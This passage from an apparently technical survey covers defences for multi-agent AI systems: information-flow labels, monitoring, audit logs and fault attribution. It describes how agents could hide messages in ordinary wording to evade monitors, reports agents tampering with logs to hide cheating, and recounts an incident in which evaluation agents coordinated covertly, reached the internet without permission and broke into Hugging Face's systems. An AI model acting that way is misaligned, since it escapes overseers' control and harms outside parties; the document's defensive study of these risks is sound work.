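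After a plan runs, SPA stores each result's value, label and a description. When the planning model later makes a new plan, it sees only the description, such as "urgency taken from the clinic's letter". If the new plan uses the stored value, the software retrieves it with its original label, so an untrusted value stays untrusted however long the agent keeps it.

SPA guarantees that tool results and stored values never reach the planning model, and that every tool call in an approved plan complies with the label rules. These guarantees depend on users being honest and the organisation setting the labels and tool policies correctly. Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano. On AgentDojo, 0.4% of attacks succeeded without label checks and none with them. On a version that split each task into several requests, 0.3% succeeded without the checks and 0.2% with them, though the benchmark counted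 two attacks as successes after SPA had rejected the plan. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the tests provide little evidence of how much security the labels add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks hardly tested delayed instructions in memory, the danger SPA addresses most directly.

### Recovering from a blocked action

An agent that reads one untrusted page may be unable to act for the rest of its task. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, published in July, looked for safe ways to continue. They proved that reading more data can never lift a block on releasing information, since it can only make the labels stricter. When APPA blocks an action, it therefore searches for an approved way around the block and tells the agent what it finds. The possible routes include:

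- completing a missing step, such as getting a manager's signature
- asking an authorised person or program to approve that exact action once
- running the data through a trusted program that removes the restricted details
- doing the risky reading in a disposable branch

A disposable branch is a temporary copy of the agent's conversation. It starts with the parent's labels, since secrets could easily be released through a copy with cleaner labels. The hospital's referral agent could open a branch, have it read the clinic's letter, and accept only a department, an urgency level and a date in return. APPA then deletes the branch's conversation, and the referral agent never sees the letter. The branch could still return "urgent" for a routine case, so the hospital must decide whether to trust values in that form. By default, APPA treats them as untrusted. Deleting a branch does not undo its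 outside actions, such as sending an email.

APPA works out what an agent's labels will be after a tool reads data, and can block the call before it starts. For example, it would block a call to a tool that both reads a confidential file and emails it. A check of the agent's current labels would find nothing wrong, because the agent has not read the file yet. If APPA allows a call, it checks the actual result before the agent sees it.

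The guarantee is that, whatever the model writes, no action can break the release rules unless a registered authority approves that exact action within its mandate. It assumes that the organisation has described every tool accurately and that the authorities and trusted programs work as intended.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 trials on two benchmarks, a public one and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 trials with APPA fully enabled. But these trials repeated 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 independent attacks would be. APPA also did far better than two versions of FIDES on Bench-Corp. That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES, because the researchers configured it themselves and gave it policies that left out several of the benchmark's rules.

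With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full APPA system completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without disposable branches and 35% without the suggested ways around a block. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the security came from the blocking rules, and these two recovery features helped the system complete tasks.

### What the guarantees cost

The tests used different tasks, models and baselines, so readers cannot use the table to rank the designs. It shows how many percentage points the share of completed tasks fell, measured without attacks except in the APPA tests.

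| Design | Compared with | Test | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | An ordinary agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34 |
| CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary agents | AssetOpsBench, five models | 22 on average, 13 for the two strongest |
| Multi-CaMeL | Ordinary agents | AssetOpsBench, five models | 25 on average, 14 for the two strongest |
| SPA | SPA without label checks | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 24 |
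| SPA with stored results | SPA without label checks | AgentDojo split into several requests | 27 |
| APPA | Agents with open policies | Bench-Corp, three models | Under 5 |

AssetOpsBench has an orchestrator divide industrial maintenance tasks among four agents. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less than the others, apparently because they were better at writing a complete plan in advance. But in some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator carried on with the wrong data because it had written its program before seeing the reply. In a hospital, the same failure could lead to a referral based on last year's scan.

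Even a perfect model would not eliminate all of the loss, because the rules forbid some of the tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The label check cannot distinguish this from obeying a planted instruction. SPA's label checks rejected about 53% of the plans in the single-request test, typically because a plan used an outside tool's result in an action that required trusted data.

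Hiding data recovers some of the tasks lost to label checks. Averaged over the four kinds of account in AgentDojo, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 84% of the tasks, compared with 42% with label checks alone and 50% with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over label checks alone grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably do better.

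### Label creep across a network

When agents pass messages, they also pass on restrictive labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how the arrangement of agents affects how these labels spread. The study used a simulation without language models, which made it possible to run millions of trials but could not show how real agents would behave.

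In the simulation, some tool calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent that receives sensitive data becomes sensitive too, even if it only passes the data along, and no one can lower a label. Gregory and colleagues measured loss as the share of a task's tool calls that the rules might block because they were sensitive or ran under a sensitive label. To find how much of this loss a better arrangement would avoid, they subtracted the loss in an ideal network, which has a direct link wherever one agent's work depends on another's and no other links.

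The main experiment used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls, five working agents and ten connection patterns: a star, a hierarchy, a ring, a fully connected network, five random networks and the ideal network for each task. The researchers simulated ten million runs for each pattern. With four sensitive calls per task, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The fully connected network did as well as the ideal one. A loss of 5 points means one extra call per task under a sensitive label.

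The star did worst because its messages pass through a hub. Once the hub has carried one sensitive message, it labels everything it carries afterwards as sensitive. Networks with a higher density, meaning a larger share of the possible links, tended to have lower losses. Across the nine fixed patterns, the rank correlation between density and loss was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had a lower loss. Losses tended to be higher when routes between agents were longer, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Avoidable loss also grew as tasks became longer.

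Adding agents reduced the total loss, because each agent has a separate context and a sensitive label in one need not reach the others. But someone has to monitor the links. A fully connected network of n agents has

n(n − 1)/2

links, which is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20. A star with 20 working agents has only 20. Full connection therefore reduces label creep but creates far more routes to monitor, and it also lets faults spread faster, as the earlier experiments on contagion found.

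Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise. If each possible link has a 30% chance of existing, the network will have 70% fewer links on average than a fully connected one. But the five-agent random network they tested happened to have seven of the ten possible links, so it achieved its good result with only 30% fewer links.

Putting the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered the total loss in every pattern. A hospital can do this without adding links, for instance by having one agent handle all psychiatric records and keeping the referral agent away from them. A hub may also do better in practice than in the simulation if it forwards data without reading it, because with hidden variables, as in FIDES or multi-CaMeL, the hub's context would not take on the data's label.

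No arrangement removed the loss completely. Even in the ideal network, sensitive data reached calls that needed it, and the results stayed sensitive. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels.

### Who may lower a label?

Zhou and Zhang distinguish two ways of relaxing the rules. Declassification releases restricted data, and endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The hospital needs declassification to tell an insurer anything drawn from a confidential file, and it needs endorsement to book an appointment based on a clinic's letter.

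A common safeguard allows declassification only when the agent's context is trusted, so that a planted instruction cannot trigger it. In Microsoft's example policy for workplace messages, a message from a trusted context goes out even when some recipients are not on the list of permitted readers, but if the context is untrusted, the software asks the user before adding readers. This policy would not have prevented the hospital's original leak, because the agent that attached the psychiatric history had read only trusted records. The hospital would need to check the readers in a trusted context too.

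A safer method is to approve one specific release. In *Agent libOS* (2026), an approval covers a single use and only the exact data, sender and destination, so it no longer applies if the agent changes the message afterwards. A clinician could approve an occasional note to the surgeon this way. For routine cases, once the hospital has decided that the surgeon may know whether a patient needs a longer appointment, a fixed program could read the psychiatric record and release only that answer.

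Some designs use a model to decide whether to allow a message or action. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model that compares a proposed message with the protected records and returns "safe" only if it classifies the two as unrelated. *GIF* (2026) first estimates which inputs most influenced an action, then uses a model to allow or deny it. These methods could release many harmless messages that the basic rule would block.

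They also change the kind of guarantee, because a fixed rule gives the same answer however an agent words its message, while a model may make an exception for some wordings. If the model wrongly approves 1% of harmful releases and a misled agent tries 100 different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The text the model inspects can also mislead it, as with any model used as a filter.

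A model can help without having this power. In Agent libOS, the model can veto a release or refer it to someone else but cannot approve it, so its mistakes may block useful work but cannot release a secret. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point out relevant evidence, while fixed rules determine whether the release goes ahead. APPA does let an organisation use a model as an authority, but only within a mandate set in advance. If the hospital limited that mandate to appointment times, the model could wrongly release an appointment time but not a diagnosis.

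Sometimes the agent can avoid declassification by redoing the work with less information. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which inputs influenced an answer, then generates a new answer from those inputs alone. If the psychiatric history did not influence the payment request, the referral agent could rewrite the request in a context without it, and the insurer would be allowed to read the result. This requires an extra run of the model. It does not help when the recipient needs the secret. For example, if a surgeon needs to know about a psychiatric drug that interacts with the anaesthetic, someone with authority has to decide whether to release that information.

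## What can monitoring detect while the systems are running?

Label rules block only what someone has thought to forbid, so a referral for the wrong knee can pass them. Monitoring is used to find problems among the actions that the rules allow, early enough for someone to intervene. Detectors can do this fairly well in tests, but in daily use, false alarms and slow human responses often cause more difficulty than the detector itself.

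### What there is to watch

A monitor can read several kinds of activity, and each leaves something out.

| What the monitor reads | What it could catch at the hospital | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | A summary that names a psychiatric drug | The same fact in words that only the recipient understands |
| Tool calls | Forty record requests in a minute | One request for the wrong patient |
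| Network traffic | A connection to an unknown address | Private data in an ordinary message to the insurer |
| Credential use | The records agent's credential in use on another machine | An authorised agent making a mistake |
| Who contacts whom | The referral agent contacting the imaging agent for the first time | A false statement between agents that talk every day |
| The model's written reasoning | A plan to get around a permission check | A plan that the model does not write down |

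The last row refers to the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. A later OpenAI investigation found agents that had tried to hide cheating by tampering with their outputs or logs. Their written reasoning described the deception very explicitly. But a hospital that rents a model may not receive its full reasoning, and it will not receive the reasoning of the insurer's agent.

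### Rules, statistics and reviewing models

A fixed rule raises an alarm whenever a stated condition occurs, such as an agent opening a fictitious patient's record. Rules run quickly and need little computing power, and staff can see why an alarm went off, but rules catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated.

Statistical anomaly detection flags departures from what is usual, as AgentGuardian does with tool calls. One common method sets the alarm threshold at

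m + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Here m is the median of past values, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from that median. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and k sets how unusual a value must be to raise an alarm. Suppose a clinician's requests to the records agent have a median of 6 an hour and a MAD of 1. With k = 3, the threshold is about 10.4, so an eleventh request in an hour raises an alarm. A few abnormal hours in the past data barely move the median. But like AgentGuardian, the method treats any misconduct already in the data it learned from as normal. It will also raise alarms when requests increase for legitimate reasons, such as a flu epidemic.

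The remaining approach is to have a second model review what the first one does. The second model can judge meaning, which the other methods mostly cannot. OpenAI's coding tool has an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. This review costs money because a model has to read another model's output. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added about 20% compute overhead. Planted text that misleads the agent can also mislead the reviewer.

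### Watching the group as a whole

Several research systems examine the whole network of agents at once. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the first, draws a graph after each round of conversation, with agents as points and their messages as links. A neural network combines each agent's text with its neighbours' and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags.

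The G-Safeguard detector was trained on labelled attacks on groups of eight agents, yet it worked on larger groups without retraining. In a group of 65 agents, 51% were misbehaving after three rounds without the detector and 12% with it. In a group of 80, it reduced the share from 23% to 2%. But when attackers used tools against groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. Because it acts at the end of a round, some agents are already compromised by the time it responds.

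Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, tried to remove that delay by checking each message before delivery. They were influenced by a small pilot with six agents, in which an attack on one agent's tools changed no single agent's measured state by more than 3%, while the state of the group as a whole changed by 52%. A monitor that looked at agents one at a time could easily have missed it. SAIGuard works as follows:

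1. The agents first do ordinary work without attacks. A neural network learns to reconstruct the normal state of each agent and of the group, and records how large its errors usually are.
2. When a message arrives, SAIGuard adds it to a simulated copy of the network and estimates how its influence would spread from agent to agent.
3. The neural network tries to reconstruct the result. A large error means that the simulated state is unlike anything in normal work. The threshold is the median formula above, with k = 3.
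4. SAIGuard blocks a suspicious message from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and has the sender write it again, so no agent has to leave the group.

Shi and colleagues compared it with six older defences in chains, trees, stars and random networks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of tasks the agents got right.

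| Defence | Planted instructions | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory | Altered messages | Average | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 63.8 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 79.5 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 89.8 |

Most of the gain over G-Safeguard came from poisoned memory and tool attacks. The two methods were nearly equal against planted instructions. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Removing the simulation lowered the detection score on the poisoned-memory test from 98.7 to 96.0 out of 100, a smaller drop than its place in the design suggests.

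Both systems read what agents write. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that instead reads the numbers inside the model as it finishes a response, and flags an agent when these differ too much from their average in normal work. On a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms, the detector scored 0.94 and the graph-based methods 0.72 when agents took turns in fixed rounds. When each agent worked at its own pace, as the hospital's and insurer's agents would, the detector scored 0.93 and the graph-based methods 0.38. The hospital could use it only for models it runs on its own computers, because the vendor keeps a hosted model's internal numbers.

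Agents can also fail without being attacked, for example by relying on out-of-date data. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that published tests of such graph detectors centre on malicious agents and planted text rather than on these honest failures. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on ordinary mistakes. Groups of agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, in which software had the right answer to every step and could label each error. The detectors depended heavily on labelled examples of errors, which a hospital would have few of, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. They had particular trouble with errors that led to later errors, which are the most important to catch. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the faulty steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so a monitor that checked only results would have missed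 them.

### Ten harmful messages in a million

About one action in five was faulty in the data that Ma and colleagues used to test detectors. Shi and colleagues attacked a group of eight agents with three harmful inputs. Real systems should have far fewer faulty actions and harmful inputs, so with the same detector, a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose a network of hospitals sends a million messages between agents every day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9.9 of the 10 on average. It will also flag 0.1% of 999,990 harmless messages, or about 1,000. Staff therefore receive about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 1% are real. In general, if N messages include h harmful ones, and the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that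 are real is

hr / (hr + (N − h)f)

Because N is so much larger than h, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the catch rate r. Raising r from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days, while cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms a day.

By the same calculation, SAIGuard's alarms would be much less reliable where attacks are rare. On the poisoned-memory test, 98.4% of its alarms were real and it caught 99.0% of the attacks. If three in eight test inputs were harmful, those scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million messages, 10 of them harmful, would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in a thousand would be real.

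A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If the network's detector caught only 80% of harmful messages but wrongly flagged 0.001% of the others, staff would get 18 alarms a day, 8 of them real, and 2 harmful messages would get through. That trade-off could be acceptable for appointment requests but too risky for instructions to an operating theatre.

### Combining signals and reading whole sequences

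Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose one reads messages, another watches credential use, and each has the error rates above. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag one in a million harmless messages. The network would get about 11 alarms a day, and roughly 10 would be real.

Detectors' errors are rarely that independent. A major road accident, for example, makes messages, record requests and credential use all unusual at once without any attack. If the second detector also flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, 200 of them would remain, and only 5% of the remaining alarms would be real. For this reason, two models that read the same text make a poor pair. Requiring both detectors to agree also misses an attack that shows up in only one signal, such as a false statement sent with a valid credential.

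Monitors can also review whole tasks. Jing and colleagues point out that a single tool call may look harmless even when the full sequence is unsafe. Opening a record, converting a letter to text and sending a message to an insurer are each routine at the hospital, but together they may mean that a psychiatric letter is being sent outside it.

Grouping messages by task also makes harmful cases a larger share of what the detector examines. If the million messages belong to 20,000 tasks, and each harmful message is in a different task, then one task in 2,000 is harmful, compared with one message in 100,000. A detector with the same error rates per task would raise about 30 alarms a day, a third of them real. Keeping those error rates would be difficult because a longer record contains more that might look odd. The verdict may also come only after the harmful step, so a practical monitor would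 check the sequence so far before each consequential action.

### When alarms outnumber reviewers

At five minutes each, 1,010 alarms take 84 hours to review, which is more than ten people can do in a working day. A reviewer who gets through 96 in a shift will find about one real alarm. People approving Claude Code's prompts paid less attention as the number of prompts grew, and there is little reason to expect alarm reviewers to do better. If the agents double their output, the alarms double too. With too few reviewers, the backlog grows every day, and they may not reach a real alarm until the harm is done. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of large agent systems.

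A second model can sort the alarms before reviewers see them. If it passes on 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 59 a day, 16% of them real, and could finish in five hours. They would also miss about one more attack every two days, and perhaps many more if an attacker learns what wording the sorting model accepts.

Software can also hold an action while a person reviews it. Holding every flagged message would delay only 0.1% of the harmless traffic, so this would be practical for most requests, but urgent referrals would need their own fast queue. Holding actions works better than only raising alarms when agents can make thousands of requests in the minutes a reviewer needs to read one alarm.

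### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A patient summary has many places where either of two words would work equally well, such as "began" and "started". If two agents share a code in which one word of each pair stands for 0 and the other for 1, a summary with 40 such choices can carry 40 bits, or five characters, and still look normal to a clinician.

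A detector without the code can only look for unnatural word choices. If the sender encrypts the message first, its zeros and ones look random, as ordinary variation in wording often does. The sender can also design the code to use each word about as often as people normally do. The text may then contain nothing for even a very capable detector to find.

The usual countermeasure is to have another model paraphrase each message before delivery, which changes the wording. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to encode reasoning steps in text in a way readers could not follow. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best codes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte. A 3,000-character page could then carry about 9 bits, which is close to the capacity of the hospital's referral form and still enough to reveal the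 answer to a yes-or-no question. These were 2023 models, and a current one might devise a code that survives paraphrasing better.

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a message, so it cannot remove a signal hidden in that meaning, such as which of two harmless symptoms the agent mentions. It can also distort a medical text by turning "no clear sign of a tear" into "no tear". For clinical facts, the hospital would do better with structured handoffs, which give an agent few choices it could use to encode a signal.

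Monitoring can also look for the effects of a hidden message. Staff could invent 200 patients in matched pairs, identical except that one of each pair has a psychiatric history, and compare how the referral agent treats them. If the agent consistently books longer appointments for the patients with a psychiatric history, even though it was never told about that history, information is leaking, whether or not anyone can decode the message. The test would miss a code that the agents use only rarely.

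### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately communicated through shared infrastructure and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a detailed account of what its staff and monitors detected.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what it meant |
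| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an evaluation and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared service | Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations and, the next day, linked the activity to Hugging Face |

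The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI's decisive alert. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face credited the discovery to anomaly detection in its own infrastructure. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

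OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Even if the estimate is right, staff would have gained much more time, two weeks, by stopping the evaluation on June 27, when people had already seen the important signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also emphasizes the warnings that the company failed to act on.

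OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule requires a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas the one on June 27 continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Hugging Face made a similar change, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promises that a severe signal will reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends.

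A hospital could adopt the 30-minute rule only for a few kinds of alert, because with 1,010 alarms a day the rule would stop the agents almost permanently. Pausing a research test takes time and costs money, but pausing the referral agent may delay an operation, so the hospital would need staff who could take over its work.

### What the monitor gets to see

A monitor that reads everything gathers all the restricted data in one place. SAIGuard, for example, models the network using every agent's role, memory, tools and past messages. At the hospital, it would hold the psychiatric notes that were kept from the referral agent. On a classified network, it could combine separate facts into a secret that no single agent held. An alarm that quotes a secret message is also secret, so only people with the right clearance and a need to know can review it, which makes reviewers even scarcer.

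False alarms make monitoring more intrusive. If reviewers read a message about a patient for each of the 1,000 false alarms a day, they will have read 200,000 messages in less than seven months, as many as the hospital has patients.

The monitor is also worth attacking, because anyone who controls it may be able to read what it reads or switch it off. Axios reported that the secrets OpenAI's agents could read in July included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The monitor therefore needs its own isolation and administrators, and it should not hold credentials that would let it act on patients' records.

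The hospital can limit the monitor to checking who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent, and open the content only after an alarm. This protects the content of most messages but not the pattern of contacts, and such a monitor would never detect the wrong knee. Alternatively, a separate detector could run beside each agent, inside the same restricted network, and send out only a category and a score from 1 to 10. Reviewers would see "possible excess data, 8" and would need a second person's approval to read the message. These reports could still leak a little information, as any form can, and they give a central monitor less information for recognising a harmful sequence.

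The hospital and the insurer are each unlikely to let the other read their agents' internal traffic. Each can monitor its own side and the messages that pass between them. A leak that involves one ordinary-looking step in each organisation may not raise an alarm in either.

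## Can an audit establish which system caused what?

An auditor with both organisations' logs may be able to reconstruct a leak that neither organisation noticed at the time. The auditor needs to find out who asked for an action, which agent took it, under what authority, on what data and with what effect. Well-designed logs can record most of this. Working out which of several steps caused the harm is harder.

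### What each record needs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about every action an agent takes. The table groups them by the question they help answer, and adds a task identifier and the full text the agent received.

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person, the task identifier and any agent that passed the request on | A clinician, task T-4417 |
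| Which agent acted? | The individual agent and the versions of its software and tools | The third running copy of the referral agent |
| Under what authority? | The delegation, the rule that the gateway applied and any human approval | A token for one payment request |
| On what data? | The text the agent received and the source of each part | A summary of the scan report |
| With what effect? | The action the model proposed, the command the software ran and the result | A request for surgery on the left knee, which the insurer approved |

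Recording both the proposed action and the executed command helps an auditor tell a model's mistake from a fault in the software around it. Reid and colleagues add that each running copy of an agent should have its own identifier, because identical copies may do different things.

An audit also needs details of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires a log to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the referral agent sent an email without showing whether it went to the surgeon or a stranger.

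Many logs keep only what agents write, which makes faults harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system look for the causes of 220 failed runs. It named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% when it had full records, but 54% and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. If the records agent writes "left knee", an auditor has to see the scan report that agent received to know whether it misread the report or copied an error.

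Logs should leave out anything that would let a reader impersonate an agent. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, forbids recording private keys or complete sensitive credentials.

### One faulty referral in three logs

Suppose the insurer has approved surgery on the wrong knee. The scan report says "right knee", and an investigator finds these entries in three logs:

| Log | Time | Entry number | What happened |
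|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's records system | 09:58 | R-881 | Records agent summarised the scan report as "left knee" |
| Hospital's records system | 10:01 | R-884 | Records agent summarised the scan report as "right knee" |
| Hospital's gateway | 10:03 | G-204 | Referral agent requested payment for the left knee |
| Insurer's claims system | 15:03 | C-577 | Insurer's agent approved the left knee |

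The referral agent asked for one summary to arrange physiotherapy and another for the surgery, but the logs don't show which summary was for which purpose. If the agent used R-881 for the payment request, it copied the records agent's mistake. If it used R-884, it received the right answer and changed it. The matching words make the first explanation more likely but do not prove it. The insurer's log is five hours ahead and does not contain the hospital's entry number, so the investigator has to match the approval to the request by policy number, which may fail if the patient has several open requests.

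A common task identifier would remove most of this guesswork. The hospital assigns T-4417 when the clinician asks for the surgery, and every later message and log entry includes it. Each entry also names the entry that led to it, so the investigator can follow C-577 back to G-204 and then to R-881. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both kinds of identifier for exchanges through the Agent2Agent protocol. *OpenAgenet* lets each system add its own identifiers but not remove the original one. Ordinary software should attach the identifiers, because a model might omit or alter them.

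*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical lending case, where four agents keep separate logs. None of the logs shows an agent using a protected characteristic, such as race, but the examiner can't reconstruct the whole decision and so can't rule out that one influenced it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their computing environments.

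### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and changing the data almost always changes the value. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

Here h(i) is the hash of entry i and H is the hash function. As a simple example, suppose each record is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from a hash of zero.

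| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary written | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Payment requested | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| Approval received | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

The hospital gives the last hash, 33, to an outside party. Later someone changes the second record from 45 to 46. Its hash becomes 30 and the last hash becomes 40, which doesn't match the 33 that the outside party holds. This toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the third record to 23 brings the last hash back to 33. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find such a substitute record for them.

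A copy of the latest hash must be stored outside the log, because an administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, notes that only an outside copy can reveal this. Entries made since the last copy was stored can still be changed without detection, so a hospital that stores a copy every hour could lose up to an hour of reliable history.

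Bindschaedler and colleagues record hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Their prototype added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and recording the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At a million actions a day, it would add about half a gigabyte of storage and cost $23 daily. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering. The hospital and the insurer probably don't need a blockchain, because they can agree on a timestamping service in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues say such a service may be cheaper and simpler.

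### What the chain cannot prove

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the entries since the hospital lodged the hash, but the entries may have been false from the start. If the records agent wrongly logged "left knee", the chain preserves the mistake. The hash also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, and warn that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine may be false.

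An agent's own log is therefore weak evidence about that agent, even with a hash chain. Zhao recommends testing whether such a log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. The hospital should have its gateway, records system and authorisation server write separate logs that the agents cannot alter. Auditors can then compare these with the agent's log. An email that appears only in the gateway's log suggests an omission by the agent, and one that appears only in the agent's log may be a fabrication. Auditors would still find no record of an action that bypassed every logging system.

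Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim testable, Zhao restricts it to emails with attachments in March and names the approval policy, the logs needed and the system that writes each one. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the agent's log lacks an identifier and the server has lost an hour of records, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. Confirming the claim would require a complete account of every email it covers.

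The hospital could test a claim such as "the insurer receives only orthopaedic notes" the same way. It would need the gateway's copy of every attachment, because a list of approved requests would not show what the referral agent attached.

### How well can models find the fault?

Long records are slow to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, which tests whether models can identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), models in the original tests identified the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

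Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on the failed runs from the hand-built systems in Who&When. Without any special method, the models named the right agent in 47% to 60% of cases but found the right step in only 3% to 12%.

Special methods do considerably better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe one that works as follows:

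1. It links each step to later steps that used its results or followed its instructions.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and what later depended on it.
4. A model compares the suspects and chooses the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films and a second agent compared it with another ranking. The final answer said the rankings shared five films, but they shared six. DeFA found that the retrieved ranking was complete and that the second agent had missed a film in it, so DeFA attributed the error to the comparison.

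*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program to recognise the faulty step from a language model's internal numbers while the model reads the record. The table compares the two methods with giving a model the whole record.

| Study | Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
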